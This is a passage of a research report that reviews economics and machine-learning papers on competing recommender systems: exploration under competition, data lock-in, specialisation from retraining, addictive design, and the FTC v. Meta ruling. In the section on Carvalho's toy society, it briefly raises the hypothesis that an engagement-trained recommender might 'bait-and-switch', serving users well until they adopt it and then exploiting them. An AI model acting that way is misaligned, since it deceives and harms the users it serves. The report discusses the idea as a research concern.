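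Greedy algorithms do not always win these simulations. In a problem with one good option and nine equally mediocre ones, Thompson sampling attracted 68% of users even after the short practice. Aridor and colleagues suggest that exploration does less harm there because none of the options is very bad. If so, fierce competition should discourage exploration most where a failed experiment drives users away.

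A head start also changes the firms' choices. When one firm had the first 200 users to itself, Thompson sampling was its best choice whatever the newcomer did, because users could not leave while it experimented. In the problem with widely differing options, the newcomer did best with a greedy algorithm but still got only 12% of later users. In reruns that removed part of the incumbent's advantage, the greedy newcomer got 34% when the incumbent kept its reputation but lost its early data, and 15% when the incumbent kept the data but lost the reputation, so data was the larger barrier.

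Users were better off with this lopsided contest than when both firms started together. Aridor and colleagues describe the pattern as an inverted U, in which moderate competition produces the best algorithms. The monopoly end of the curve rests partly on their assumption that a monopolist would use the greedy algorithm because it is the easiest to deploy. A monopolist that earned more from satisfied users would choose the best algorithm available and could learn from all users at once. The paper's case that fierce competition discourages exploration is therefore stronger than its case that monopoly does.

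### Users who benefit from one another's data

Those users leave after one recommendation and never profit from what the platform learns. People who open the same app every evening do. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022), in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, analyse a market of users who stay. Their game runs in this order:

1. Two platforms each commit to a bandit algorithm.
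2. All N users choose a platform at the same time, knowing both algorithms, and stay until the end.
3. In every round, each user gets a recommendation and a reward, and each platform learns from the rewards of all its own users.

A user wants the largest total reward over time, though later rewards may count for less. A platform wants as many users as possible. The same two algorithms can lead to several equilibria among users, so in the model a platform judges an algorithm by the smallest number of users it could have in any of them.

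The central quantity is R_A(n), the reward a user can expect from algorithm A when n users share it. It normally rises with n because more users produce more data. R_A(1) is the expected reward when the platform can learn from only that user.

With a single user, competition leads to the algorithm that is best for her. If neither platform offered it, either could win her by switching to it, so she gets max R(1), the highest reward any algorithm can give a lone user. With N users, the ideal is max R(N), the reward from the best algorithm when it learns from all of them. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that competition does not guarantee this. Users never get less than max R(1), but if the platforms can choose from a wide enough range of algorithms, every reward level between max R(1) and max R(N) can occur in equilibrium.

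The proof first shows that all users gather on one platform. Suppose instead that N₁ users are on platform A, N₂ are on platform B, and nobody wants to move. A's users would get R_B(N₂ + 1) by moving, so this cannot exceed the R_A(N₁) that they have now. Likewise, R_A(N₁ + 1) cannot exceed R_B(N₂). Together:

R_B(N₂ + 1) ≤ R_A(N₁) < R_A(N₁ + 1) ≤ R_B(N₂)

This would mean that B gets worse when it gains a user, which contradicts the assumption that more data never makes a platform worse. So everyone is on the same platform, say A. A user who switched to B by herself would be its only source of data, so she stays as long as R_A(N) is at least R_B(1). This can hold even if B's algorithm is better than A's at every number of users.

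### A hundred users on the wrong platform

An invented example with 100 users shows how large the loss can be. The numbers are average rewards per recommendation, and the good algorithm does at least as well as any other, whether it has 1 user or 100.

| | With 1 user | With 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Good algorithm | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Poor algorithm | Below 0.6 | 0.7 |

All 100 users happen to be on the platform with the poor algorithm. Anyone who moved to the good platform alone would get 0.6 instead of 0.7, so nobody moves, even though each user would get 0.9 if they all moved together. The poor platform doesn't have to improve, because it already has every user and its rival could not attract a single one, whatever algorithm it used.

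If the poor algorithm gave users only 0.55, the first user would switch to the good platform to get 0.6. Her data would improve the good platform and her departure would not improve the poor one, so the next user would have at least as much reason to switch. Soon everyone would be getting 0.9. Competition therefore ensures that these users get at least 0.6, but they may get anything between 0.6 and 0.9.

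The first platform to enter gets all the users, and a later one can win them only by giving a user who switches alone more than the incumbent gives each of its 100 users. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that this can lead to the worst outcome in the range, and that the problem grows if the incumbent has collected data before its rival arrives.

The trap depends on people moving one at a time. If the good algorithm yields 0.72 to each of ten users, ten friends who moved together would gain immediately, and the other 90 would then want to join them. A user agent, an AI system that compares platforms for someone, could perhaps organise such a move. The good platform could also compensate its first users for bad service while its algorithm explores, as Aridor and colleagues suggest firms able to set prices might do. A free app can't cut its price, but it can start by showing few ads, as Meta did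 with Reels.

Users might also fail to gather on one platform. If both platforms ran the poor algorithm and each user chose between them by tossing a coin, each platform would get data from about 50 users, and the reward might be 0.5 instead of 0.7. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that quality can fall well below the lone-user level when users randomise, so the floor of 0.6 holds only if users make a definite choice.

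This model and *Competing Bandits* seem to disagree about short-sighted users because they measure different things. If users care only about the first recommendation, the number of others sharing the algorithm doesn't matter, because that recommendation comes before any data. The range from max R(1) to max R(N) then shrinks to a single point, and competition gives users exactly what they want. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore interpret the greedy equilibrium as a success, whereas Aridor and colleagues count it as a loss. A greedy firm gives each arriving user the best recommendation it can, but later users are worse off because nobody experimented on the earlier ones.

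### Why pooling the data is not enough

The 100 users are stuck because anyone who leaves loses the benefit of the other 99 people's data. One remedy is to make the platforms share that data. *Competition Policy for the Digital Era*, a 2019 European Union report, is among those to have proposed shared access. A user could then move to the good platform and still benefit from the other users' data.

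Jagadeesan and colleagues show that sharing creates a different problem. The person who sees an experimental recommendation bears the loss, while everyone benefits from the result. Suppose a viewer loses 0.15 by watching one experimental clip, and the result is worth 0.01 to each of 100 viewers, including her. The result is worth 1.00 to the group, far more than she loses. If a platform shows everyone one such clip, each viewer gains 100 × 0.01 − 0.15 = 0.85.

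Now suppose a rival offers the same service without the experiments, and both platforms draw on the pooled data. A viewer who switches still benefits from the other 99 experiments without undergoing one herself, so she gains 0.99 instead of 0.85. The other viewers have the same reason to switch, and once they all do, nobody experiments and nobody gains anything. If each platform kept its own data, she would lose access to the 99 results by switching and gain nothing. The exclusive data that locks users into a poor platform also lets a good platform ask its users to accept some experiments.

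The general argument links the platforms' game to one that the economists Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris had studied, in which people experiment individually but see one another's results. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that two platforms using the same algorithm are in equilibrium exactly when each user, if she could choose her own algorithm to run on the pooled data, would choose that one if everyone else did. Each platform has to offer what the individual user wants, which is an algorithm that leaves the exploring to other users.

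They work this out for a choice between a safe option with a known reward and a risky one that may be better or worse. If both platforms use the same algorithm, there is only one equilibrium level of quality, and it is always below max R(N). Exploration does not have to collapse as it does in the invented case. Quality also stays above max R(1) when users value future rewards as much as present ones and the platforms have some outside information. In more general settings with pooled data, equilibrium quality is still at least max R(1) when both platforms use the same algorithm, provided that extra data never makes an algorithm worse for its users.

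In this risky-option case, a data-sharing mandate would rule out both the best and the worst outcomes. If pooling led to a reward of 0.8 in the 100-user market, a mandate would help users stuck at 0.7 but hurt users who already had the good algorithm, whose reward would drop from 0.9 to 0.8. A regulator would need to know which situation the market was in, which is hard to tell from outside because all the users are on one platform in both cases.

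Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that it would be better to keep the data separate and steer the market towards a good equilibrium, but they don't say how. Regulators would have to identify the better algorithm and then persuade or pay people to move to it, which seems a lot to ask.

There are also options between separate and fully pooled data. When data is pooled in the model, each platform sees every result immediately and for free. A platform would have more reason to explore if the law let it keep new results to itself for a few months or charge rivals for them, though some lock-in would remain. Patents make a similar compromise for inventors. The model covers neither option, so its findings are stronger evidence against complete, immediate sharing than against sharing in general.

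### A user who can leave at any moment

The most important assumption here is that users choose a platform once and stay there. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue informally that with pooled data, switching would not change the equilibrium much if platforms can mix algorithms. They leave switching with separate data to future work, although it is much closer to how people use apps.

*How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) models a multi-homing user who can switch freely between two platforms at any moment. Each platform can show her mass-market content, which she likes with a known probability, or niche content, which helps the platform learn her tastes. In the paper's illustrations, she likes mass-market content 70% of the time, and niche content 80% of the time if it is the right kind for her or 20% if it is the wrong kind.

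A short-sighted algorithm shows niche content only if that is most likely to please the user now. If p is the platform's confidence that it has identified the right kind, this requires 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.7, so p must be above 83%. A forward-looking algorithm accepts a lower p because the user's reaction will improve later recommendations. The threshold depends on the discount rate, which measures how quickly future rewards lose value. At a discount rate of 1, the formula that Cao and colleagues derive gives a threshold of 64%.

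This threshold depends on the firm's own discount rate under monopoly and on the user's under competition. A user with a discount rate of 1 wants the platform to keep trying niche content until its confidence falls to 64%. At a rate of 10, her limit is 78%, and it approaches 83% as she becomes more impatient. If a platform experiments beyond her limit, she leaves for the other one. Competition therefore reduces exploration if users are less patient than firms and increases it if they are more patient. Either way, the user gets the best outcome by her own time preferences.

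A monopolist that upgrades from the short-sighted to the forward-looking algorithm can therefore hurt a user who is impatient enough, because it shows her more experiments than she would like. But she always gains when both platforms in a competitive market upgrade.

The firms themselves may regret upgrading. Cao and colleagues simulated the average earnings of two identical firms before subtracting the cost of the better algorithm:

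| | User's discount rate is 1 | User's discount rate is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm upgrades | 2.99 each | 2.99 each |
| One firm upgrades | 5.87 for that firm, 0.97 for the other | 3.79 for that firm, 2.45 for the other |
| Both firms upgrade | 3.57 each | 3.22 each |

Suppose the upgrade costs 1. With the more patient user, both firms upgrade and end up with 2.57 each, less than if neither had upgraded. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the autoplay example, except that here the user benefits. With the very impatient user, neither firm upgrades, because a firm that upgraded alone would see its payoff fall from 2.99 to 2.79.

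Cao and colleagues reach a much more favourable view of competition than the 100-user example suggests. Besides letting users switch freely, their model has each platform learn about a user only from her own reactions. This resembles the one-user case, where Jagadeesan and colleagues found that competition works perfectly even though the user cannot switch. The trap appears when people benefit from one another's data. A real video app learns from millions of users who can leave at any moment, but neither model combines shared data with free switching.

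### How far real apps fit

The three papers consist of mathematics and simulations, so how well they describe real platforms depends on their assumptions. In one respect, real users are probably harder to trap than the 100 users in the example, because many people use several apps, as the experiments on Facebook and Instagram users showed. If each of the 100 users spent a tenth of their time on the good platform, it would get about as much data as ten full-time users provide. It could then offer the 0.72 from the earlier example, and everyone would want to move there.

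At first, people would spend that time on the good platform because of a friend's link or a creator who posts only there, not for its recommendations. Such visits would supply the platform with data, as the random users in *Competing Bandits* do for a firm that explores. The effect may be slow. In the simulations with widely differing options, when 10% of choices were random, Thompson sampling had won only 43% of users from a greedy rival after 2,000 arrivals, but 66% after 5,000 and 76% after 10,000.

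The prediction that everybody gathers on one platform doesn't match the apps in the Meta case well. TikTok took time from Facebook and Instagram despite arriving later, though its company already had users, and therefore data, in other countries. Extra data may also matter less at that scale. If an algorithm learns almost as much from 100 million people as from 200 million, two large platforms can offer similar quality and both survive.

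Aridor and colleagues reply that this argument about diminishing returns, which some economists make, treats each firm in isolation. In their simulations, competition turned even a small initial data advantage into a large difference in market share. This seems a fair warning for a new app with few users, but it is less convincing for TikTok and Instagram, whose recommender systems have both learned from users for years.

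All three models also assume that a platform can observe the reward its users care about. Real systems learn from engagement instead, so a platform that explores more efficiently may only get better at producing engagement. In that case, max R(N) would be an upper limit on engagement, not on user welfare.

The models in which several users share data also assume that the same option is best for everyone. If tastes differ, users would rather share an algorithm with people like them than with as many people as possible, so two platforms could each keep a different audience. Aridor and colleagues leave open whether competing firms would learn to specialise in this way. A system that retrains on the users it attracts might do so without anyone planning it.

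## What happens when rival systems keep learning from the users they win?

A platform's users determine what its recommender system can learn. If a video app attracts mainly football fans, most of the reactions it logs come from them, and the next training run makes it better at pleasing them. People who prefer cooking videos then have less reason to open the app, so it logs even fewer of their reactions. Two apps that start with the same algorithm and almost the same audience could end up with different audiences without either firm deciding to serve a niche.

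### Two groups and two systems

In an invented example, half of all users belong to group X and half to group Y. System A makes the right recommendation 60% of the time for X users and 40% for Y users, and system B does the reverse. Both systems retrain after every round, and each system's accuracy for a group in the next round equals that group's share of the system's training data.

If users choose in proportion to accuracy, 60% of X users and 40% of Y users go to A. X users then make up 60% of A's data, so A's accuracy and everything else stay the same.

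Now suppose users react more sharply and choose in proportion to the square of accuracy. X users then favor A by odds of 0.36 to 0.16, so 69.2% of them pick it. Since Y users favor B by the same odds, X's share of A's data rises from 60% to 69.2%, then to 83.5% and 96.2%.

| Round | A's accuracy for X | X users who choose A | Accuracy users experience | A's accuracy across both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
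| 1 | 60% | 69.2% | 53.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 83.5% | 62.9% | 50% |
| 3 | 83.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% | 50% |
| 4 | 96.2% | 99.8% | 96.1% | 50% |

Every round squares the odds, so a small difference between the two systems grows quickly. If users reacted less than proportionally, the difference would shrink and the systems would become alike.

A's accuracy across the whole population never improves. Its users are better off only because a growing share of them are people it suits. An analyst at A who looked only at the log would conclude that the system had improved from 54% to 96%, and would discover the mistake only when the firm tried to win over Y users.

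The example assumes that A must forget about Y as it learns about X. A model with enough capacity could learn about both groups, and the amount of data would matter as well as the mix.

### Specialisation that nobody planned

In *Competing AI*, Ginart, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran a similar loop with real learning algorithms. Each system starts with a small random sample of data. Users then arrive one at a time, every system makes a prediction for the new user, and the user picks one system. Only that system receives the user's data.

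One parameter sets how well informed users are. At 0, they pick at random. At 2, a user is about 7 times as likely to pick a given system that is right about her as one that is wrong, and at 8, about 3,000 times as likely. She only needs some idea of which system tends to suit her, and doesn't have to know the right answer.

Ginart and colleagues used three standard datasets: Postures (recordings of hand positions), Adult Income (records of individuals) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). The systems were either neural networks or nearest-neighbour models, which base a prediction on the most similar earlier cases. When four neural networks competed for well-informed users on Postures, they came to specialise in different hand positions. One became good at recognising "stop" and another "fist", but they did badly on most other positions. With eight systems on Adult Income, one came to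 specialise in men and another in women. All the systems had used the same algorithm, so the differences came from chance variation in their first samples.

To measure the effect of competition, the researchers compared each competing system with one that received the same number of users, chosen at random. Competition lowered accuracy on the general population, and the drop was larger when users were better informed. James Zou, one of the paper's authors, says in Stanford HAI's *When Algorithms Compete, Who Wins?* (2020), "It doesn't matter how much data you have, you will always see these effects." That "always" is stronger than the paper's theorems, which show that the loss never disappears for some populations. In linear regression with perfectly informed users, for instance, the average error of two competitors can stay a third higher than a single system's, however long they learn.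 A larger initial sample reduces the guaranteed loss.

The quality that users experience follows a different pattern, because they don't pick systems at random. It often rose with the number of competitors and then fell. For nearest-neighbour models on Postures, it peaked at 16 systems. More systems give users a better chance of finding one that suits them, but they also split a fixed amount of data into smaller portions, until no system performs well. The Stanford HAI article confuses the two measures when it describes this as a decline in quality "for the general population".

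Whether such a peak exists depends on how well users can choose. If they choose blindly, one system with all the data is best, but if they choose very well, many weak specialists can serve them. In a worked case in the paper, an intermediate number of systems is best when users are roughly 2 to 7 times as likely to pick a right system as a wrong one.

In real markets the total amount of data may not be fixed, since a new app can draw people away from television or sleep and so create new data. Ginart and colleagues also simulated users who returned repeatedly and learned from experience which recommender to trust. Specialisation and the peak still appeared, so neither depends on users coming only once.

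### Where the audiences settle

In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) prove what such a market settles into under fairly general conditions. In their model, groups of people divide their time among several systems. Without planning ahead, each group gradually shifts time towards systems that make smaller errors for it, and each system adjusts its model to reduce the average error on its current audience.

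The total error never rises. It is the sum of each group's error on each system, weighted by the time the group spends there. When a group moves some of its time to a better system, its own part of the total falls, and when a system retrains, its audience's part falls. The total therefore keeps falling until no small change can reduce it further.

These low points are nearly always segmented, with each group spending all its time on one system. A segmented market is stable if every group strictly prefers the system it uses, and unstable if any group would rather switch. A group can also split its time in a stable market, but only if all the systems it uses are equally good for it and none could serve it better. Even a tiny change in the groups' tastes can upset that balance.

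In one simulation, three groups of equal size began by dividing their time evenly between two systems. Tiny disturbances split the market, and which groups ended up together depended on the disturbance. Another simulation used California census data to predict commuting times for six racial groups. Each group began by dividing its time roughly evenly among three systems and ended up using only one.

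The result applies only to people who would eventually spend all their time on the best system if the systems stopped changing. This excludes someone who always spends a fifth of her time on one app out of habit. It also excludes the users in the invented example who choose in proportion to accuracy, because they keep choosing the worse system 40% of the time, no matter how long it stays worse.

The Facebook and Instagram experiments showed that many people use several apps, so complete segmentation by person is unlikely. Segmentation by purpose is more plausible. Dean and colleagues point out that a "group" in their model can be a type of task, so one person might use one chatbot for creative writing and another for homework. The same person could watch cooking videos on one app and football on another, and each app would collect data on only one of those interests.

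### Who gains from specialisation

Even though total error falls, the market can get stuck at a bad local minimum. Suppose three groups of users differ only in how fast-paced they like a feed: 45% of users prefer a pace of 0, 45% prefer 1, and 10% prefer 5. Two systems each offer a single pace, and a user's dissatisfaction is the square of the difference between the pace she gets and the pace she prefers.

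The best arrangement puts the two large groups together at a pace of 0.5 and gives the small group its own system. Average dissatisfaction is then about 0.23. But if the market starts with the first large group alone on one system, the second large group and the small one share the other system at a pace of about 1.7. Average dissatisfaction is then 1.3, nearly six times as high, and the small group suffers most. No group wants to switch, because the other system's pace is further from its ideal, and each system already serves its current audience as well as it can.

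Dean and colleagues find that minorities can do better with several systems than with one, since a group that a single system serves poorly may find another that suits it. But a small group may still be served poorly, because it carries little weight in the average error of any system it shares with a large one. In a simulation with 50 groups, the total error fell as the researchers split systems in two, but some groups ended up worse off. The model leaves out the error that comes from training on small samples, which is why it shows no peak like the one that Ginart and colleagues found.

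Newcomers are another group at risk. By the fourth round of the invented example, a Y user who follows a friend's link to A gets a good recommendation less than 4% of the time, and she will probably leave before A learns anything from her. The harm is minor on a video app, but the Stanford HAI article describes a more serious case, in which a bank's model has learned mostly from white, middle-aged customers and so overlooks young Hispanic applicants who would repay their loans.

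Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, call this the "overspecialization trap". In their model, users sometimes follow a fixed loyalty to one platform and otherwise pick the system that serves them best. If loyalty decides at least half of their choices, then in some markets a system ends up arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even though a single model could have served everyone well.

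Narang and colleagues propose that a system learn from its rivals' predictions. A streaming firm could open accounts on a competitor's service and see what it recommends to different kinds of people. Chatbot developers already do something similar when they train one language model on another's answers. In a test with Alabama census data, the researchers let one of five systems query its rivals, using for each kind of person the rival that such people prefer. Its accuracy at predicting employment rose from about 60% to 78%, within roughly one percentage point of a model trained on everyone's data. About 50 queries were enough in a separate test. The system made all its queries at the start, and the researchers warn that systems might become unstable if they continually learn from one another.

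*Competing AI* gives each system only the data of users who pick it, while *Competition over data* (2022) lets systems buy more data. Buying data improves each system's predictions but can lower the quality users experience, because the systems become alike and a user whom one of them serves badly no longer has a good alternative.

The two papers differ on how users are affected when a system learns from people outside its own audience, and the answer depends largely on whether one model can serve everybody. Narang and colleagues' guarantees are useful only if such a model exists. In the two-group example it doesn't, so if A and B pooled their data, each would be right half the time for everyone, and users would lose the 96% accuracy they had reached. Modern recommender systems are flexible enough to treat football fans and cooks differently, so medium-sized and large groups would probably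 be better served by systems that learn about outsiders than by systems kept apart. A small group with unusual tastes may still be better off with a separate system.

### When systems change the tastes they learn

So far, this report has assumed that users move between systems but keep their tastes. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) notes that designers often treat viewers' preferences as static, although recommendations shape behaviour. If an app makes its viewers more like its existing audience, it needs to win fewer such viewers from elsewhere.

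Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir (2024), in *Influencing Bandits*, model an operator who tries to change users' tastes. In a population of football fans and cooking fans, for example, the operator might want as many football fans as possible. When a viewer likes a clip, the population shifts slightly towards the clip's subject, and a dislike shifts it towards the other subject.

The best strategy can, perversely, be to show users content they will probably dislike. If football fans like 70% of football clips but only 10% of cooking clips, showing a fan a football clip has a 70% chance of shifting the population towards football. Showing a cooking clip has a 90% chance, because disliking it also shifts the population towards football. This seems far-fetched for sport, but less so for politics, where a post from the other side may harden a reader's views.

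A viewer who keeps getting clips she dislikes may also turn against the app. Nadkarni and colleagues include this when they add a second operator who wants more cooking fans. Viewers favour the system that has pleased people of their type, and a disliked clip makes its rival more popular. Their simulations produced two outcomes:

- One system wins most viewers of both types. This happens when one operator's best strategy is to show people what they already like, while the other's is to show them what they like less. The first operator's favoured taste becomes the majority, though a smaller one than it would be without a rival.
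- The population polarises. This happens when each operator's best strategy is to show everyone the same subject. Football fans gather on one system and cooking fans on the other, or the reverse if the operators are relying on dislike.

Competition thus limits an operator's influence in the first case and divides the audience in the second. Nadkarni and colleagues call the results preliminary. Both operators care only about changing tastes, whereas most platforms care more about keeping users. An operator who wanted only popularity would show everyone what they like, and any change in tastes would be a side effect.

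Surveys could easily miss such changes. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) shows, in a model with one recommender, that individual opinions can shift a lot while the distribution across the population looks the same. If a thousand football fans turn to cooking and a thousand cooking fans turn to football, polls taken before and after would show no change. To detect the shift, researchers would have to follow the same people over time.

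### Rival recommenders in a toy society

Competition might also protect people from a recommender that serves them badly. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) tests this in a simulated network of 1,000 users who repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Users tend to copy neighbours who do better, and they try to replace ties to defectors, who exploit others instead of cooperating. A recommender suggests each replacement. The number of replaced ties stands for engagement, and the final share of cooperators stands for the good of society.

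Carvalho trained recommenders for each goal in smaller networks, but replaced them with simple rules in the competition runs. In those runs, the "aligned" recommender suggests random cooperators, and the stand-in for an engagement maximiser suggests random users of any kind. Some users start instead with a local rule that suggests a neighbour of the person they want to drop. Users can switch recommenders by copying a neighbour's choice.

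| Recommenders at the start | Final share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| Engagement only | 6% |
| Local rule only | 0% |
| Aligned only | 52% |
| 90% local rule, 10% engagement | 0% |
| 90% local rule, 10% aligned | 36% |
| 90% engagement, 10% aligned | 47% |
| 90% local rule, 10% a mix of four others | 43% |

Three of the four competition runs did far better than the engagement stand-in alone, and Carvalho concludes that competition generally leaves the toy society better off. But in all three, at least one competitor recommended cooperators. In the fourth run, which had no such competitor, cooperation died out. The results therefore support the narrower claim that a good recommender can spread from a small base if users are free to copy one another. They don't show that competition would produce a good recommender where none exists.

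The stand-in is also a poor engagement maximiser. Users replaced nearly six times as many ties when it competed with the aligned recommender as when it had the network to itself. Carvalho suggests that a recommender trained on engagement in the presence of rivals might use a "bait-and-switch", serving users well until most of them have adopted it and then exploiting them. The competition runs use fixed rules, which can't do that, so they leave out what may be the most worrying strategy.

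### How little field evidence there is

None of these papers follows people as they move between real platforms. The separate papers by Ginart, Dean and Narang and their colleagues use data on real people or objects, but the researchers simulated the choice of system. Narang and colleagues, for example, assigned loyalties in the film and census data by grouping people with similar characteristics. The models of changing tastes use no data on actual viewers.

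Real markets do look somewhat segmented. Dean and colleagues point out that Facebook's American users tend to be older and TikTok's younger, and that most people who stream music in China use Tencent while most in Mexico use Spotify. They don't claim retraining is the main cause. Friends, language, marketing and the order in which services arrived could all produce the same pattern, and retraining might only reinforce it.

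A proper test would track how well a system serves different groups after its audience changes for some outside reason. India's TikTok ban caused such a change by sending many people to Instagram who hadn't chosen to leave TikTok. If the models are right, Instagram's recommendations should have improved most for the kinds of people who arrived in large numbers, and perhaps worsened for others. Meta could check its logs for that pattern in clicks and viewing times, but the published evidence from its court case includes only the minutes people spent.

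## Does rivalry for attention make services better or more addictive?

India's TikTok ban removed one of Instagram's closest rivals. On the standard view of competition, the ban hurt Instagram's Indian users, because a firm whose users have fewer alternatives can show them more ads or let its videos get worse. The opposing view is that an app can also win time from rivals by becoming harder to stop using, as the two apps in the opening example did by adopting autoplay. On this view, Instagram had less reason to add such features once TikTok was gone.

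The two views concern different decisions. A person decides whether to use an app and, once she has opened it, how long to stay. Better videos make her more likely to open the app and to stay longer. A feature that keeps her scrolling after she has stopped enjoying herself only lengthens her stay, and may deter her from using the app if she expects it.

### How a worse app can win more time

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, turn these two decisions into a game:

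1. Each platform chooses how addictive to make its service.
2. A user sees these choices and decides which platforms to join.
3. She divides her time among the platforms she has joined, and each one earns more the longer she stays.

Here, one service is more addictive than another if it gives the user less total benefit for any given amount of time, but an extra minute on it adds more benefit. The user would therefore rather not join the more addictive service, but spends longer on it if she does.

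In the version that Ichihashi and Kim use for their graphs, a user who spends *a* hours on a platform gets a benefit of 1 − e^−(*a* − *d*), where *d* is the platform's addictiveness. Each hour also takes away 0.5, the value of whatever else she could have done. One way to picture *d* is as the hours of filler she must sit through before she gets anything from the app. After that, each minute is worth a little less than the one before.

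Suppose she can spend at most 36 minutes a day. A single platform without filler already gets all 36, so it gains nothing by adding any. Two platforms without filler get 18 minutes each. If one of them adds 2 minutes of filler, she makes up for it by spending 19 minutes there and 17 on the other, so making the app worse gains it a minute. Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep adding filler until they have about 4 minutes each, beyond which she would drop one of them. Neither gains anything, since each still gets 18 minutes.

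The same formula gives these results for other amounts of time, with her net benefit multiplied by 100:

| Most time she can spend | One platform | Two competing platforms |
|---|---|---|
| 36 minutes | No filler; benefit 15 | 4 minutes of filler on each; benefit 11 |
| 60 minutes | 18 minutes of filler; benefit 0 | 10 minutes of filler on each; benefit 7 |
| 120 minutes | 18 minutes of filler; benefit 0 | 18 minutes of filler on each; benefit 0 |

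When she has 36 minutes, competition hurts her. If the two platforms had agreed to leave out the filler, her benefit would have been 22. When she has 60 minutes, competition helps. A single platform can now use filler to make her stay longer, and adds it until she is about to quit the app. A second platform gives her somewhere else to go, so both have to limit their filler. When she has 120 minutes, she has enough time for both apps, and each behaves as it would without a competitor.

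The result therefore depends on whether addictive features mostly move time between platforms or take it from other activities. In the payment experiment, people spent much of the time they took away from Facebook off their phones, which suggests total time on apps can grow. That would put real platforms nearer the lower rows, where competition helps or makes no difference.

Two further results support the pessimistic view. The table applies when addictive features cost nothing to build. If they are expensive enough, competing platforms build more of them than cooperating platforms would, however much time users have. Cooperating platforms weigh the expense only against the extra time they gain together, while a competing platform also counts the time it takes from its rival. Recommender systems are expensive to develop, but it isn't clear how much of that expense comes from making them addictive.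 The second result is that competition among enough platforms makes users worse off than cooperation would, whatever their time limit. This holds under a technical condition on how valuable the first moments on an unaddictive app are.

The 36-minute case also rests on a generous assumption. The single platform earns the same with or without a little filler, and Ichihashi and Kim assume that it picks the version that is better for the user. If it picked the worst version she would accept, she would gain nothing from a monopoly. They show that this assumption is unnecessary when addictive features cost money.

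In the model, filler stays limited because users know how addictive each app is and can refuse to join. Ichihashi and Kim say this assumption describes someone who recognises her weakness and stays away as a precaution. It hardly describes a child opening a first account. Competition may therefore still harm the youngest users while helping them much less.

### Time limits and subscriptions

If platforms add filler to win more time, a limit on time should reduce the filler as well as the time users spend. The user with 120 minutes spends an hour on each app, including 18 minutes of filler, and ends up no better off than if she had joined neither. If a regulator limits her to 60 minutes in total, the platforms cut the filler to 10 minutes each and her benefit rises to 7. The best total limit is about 32 minutes, which raises her benefit to 11.

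A total limit never removes all the filler from competing apps, because they still compete for shares of her limited time. Ichihashi and Kim mention a separate limit for each platform as an alternative. In the example, a limit of about 42 minutes per app would remove the filler completely and raise her benefit to 31. She would choose to spend that long on an app without filler, so adding filler could not gain the app any more time.

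People cannot get the same result by setting their own limits. One user among millions has no influence on how a platform designs its service, so in the model nobody voluntarily gives up any time, even though everyone would gain if they all did.

A platform that charges a flat subscription fee earns nothing from extra minutes, so it has no reason to add filler. But the fee can reduce the user's benefit by more than the filler did. A user with 36 minutes would get a benefit of 8 from two subscription apps, compared with 11 from two free ones.

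A platform can take from a user, in fees or in filler, only as much as she would lose by dropping it. If she drops one of two addictive apps, she can spend the freed 18 minutes on the other, where she has already sat through the filler and each extra minute is worth a lot to her. She therefore loses less by dropping an addictive app, so each app has to leave her more of the benefit. Ichihashi and Kim prove this for users whose total time is fixed. With a single platform, a subscription fee takes her whole benefit.

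### Chips and salad

According to Ichihashi and Kim, competition always improves the service if a feature raises both the total benefit and the value of an extra minute. Whether competition helps therefore depends on what kind of feature platforms add, which engagement data can't show. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host. Guests may finish both the chips and the salad whenever the host refills them, but be glad of more salad and wish he would stop bringing chips, and he can't tell this from the empty bowls alone.

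Telling a better service from a more addictive one requires distinguishing what people do on impulse ("system 1") from what they want on reflection ("system 2"). A video app could raise a viewer's time from 30 to 45 minutes by offering better videos, or by starting the next clip just as she is about to leave. The log would show 15 extra minutes either way, but her welfare rises in the first case and may fall in the second. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that even a well-meaning platform can cater to users' impulses while believing that it gives them what they want on reflection.

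They also warn against treating every appeal to impulse as harmful. Autoplay, for example, is fine for someone who wants to hear a whole concert. Some people who can't stop after a few minutes give up an app entirely, and the app's design partly determines whether they have to.

In the antitrust case *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the FTC claimed that Meta had let its apps deteriorate, pointing to more ads, falling scores in user surveys and a lack of posts from friends. Judge Boasberg rejected all of this. He found that the apps had continuously improved, and thought it impossible to believe that people would prefer the versions of ten years ago.

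He accepted the testimony of Meta's head of survey research that the surveys measure the company's reputation more than its products. Scores rose when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that he would give away much of his wealth, and they differ between countries even though the apps are the same. People told Meta that they wanted more posts from friends, but time on the app hardly changed when Facebook raised or lowered the amount of those posts by 20%.

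Boasberg gave most weight to a test in which Meta withheld Reels from a control group of Instagram users. People who had Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. He took this as a sign that users wanted Reels, whatever they said in surveys.

The extra 48% could be chips, by Kleinberg and colleagues' argument. The other two figures are more informative. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) describes an app whose addictive content makes each session longer but drives people away, so they start fewer sessions. Reels lengthened the average visit by up to a third, but people also came back more often and fewer of them quit. That looks more like an improvement than pure filler, though it doesn't rule out a habit that people regret, since a compulsion would also bring them back.

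Boasberg also left open whether the apps, though better than before, were still worse than they would have been with more competition. He treated that as a harm the FTC could raise only after it had proved a monopoly.

### What ads cost, and whether a split would reduce them

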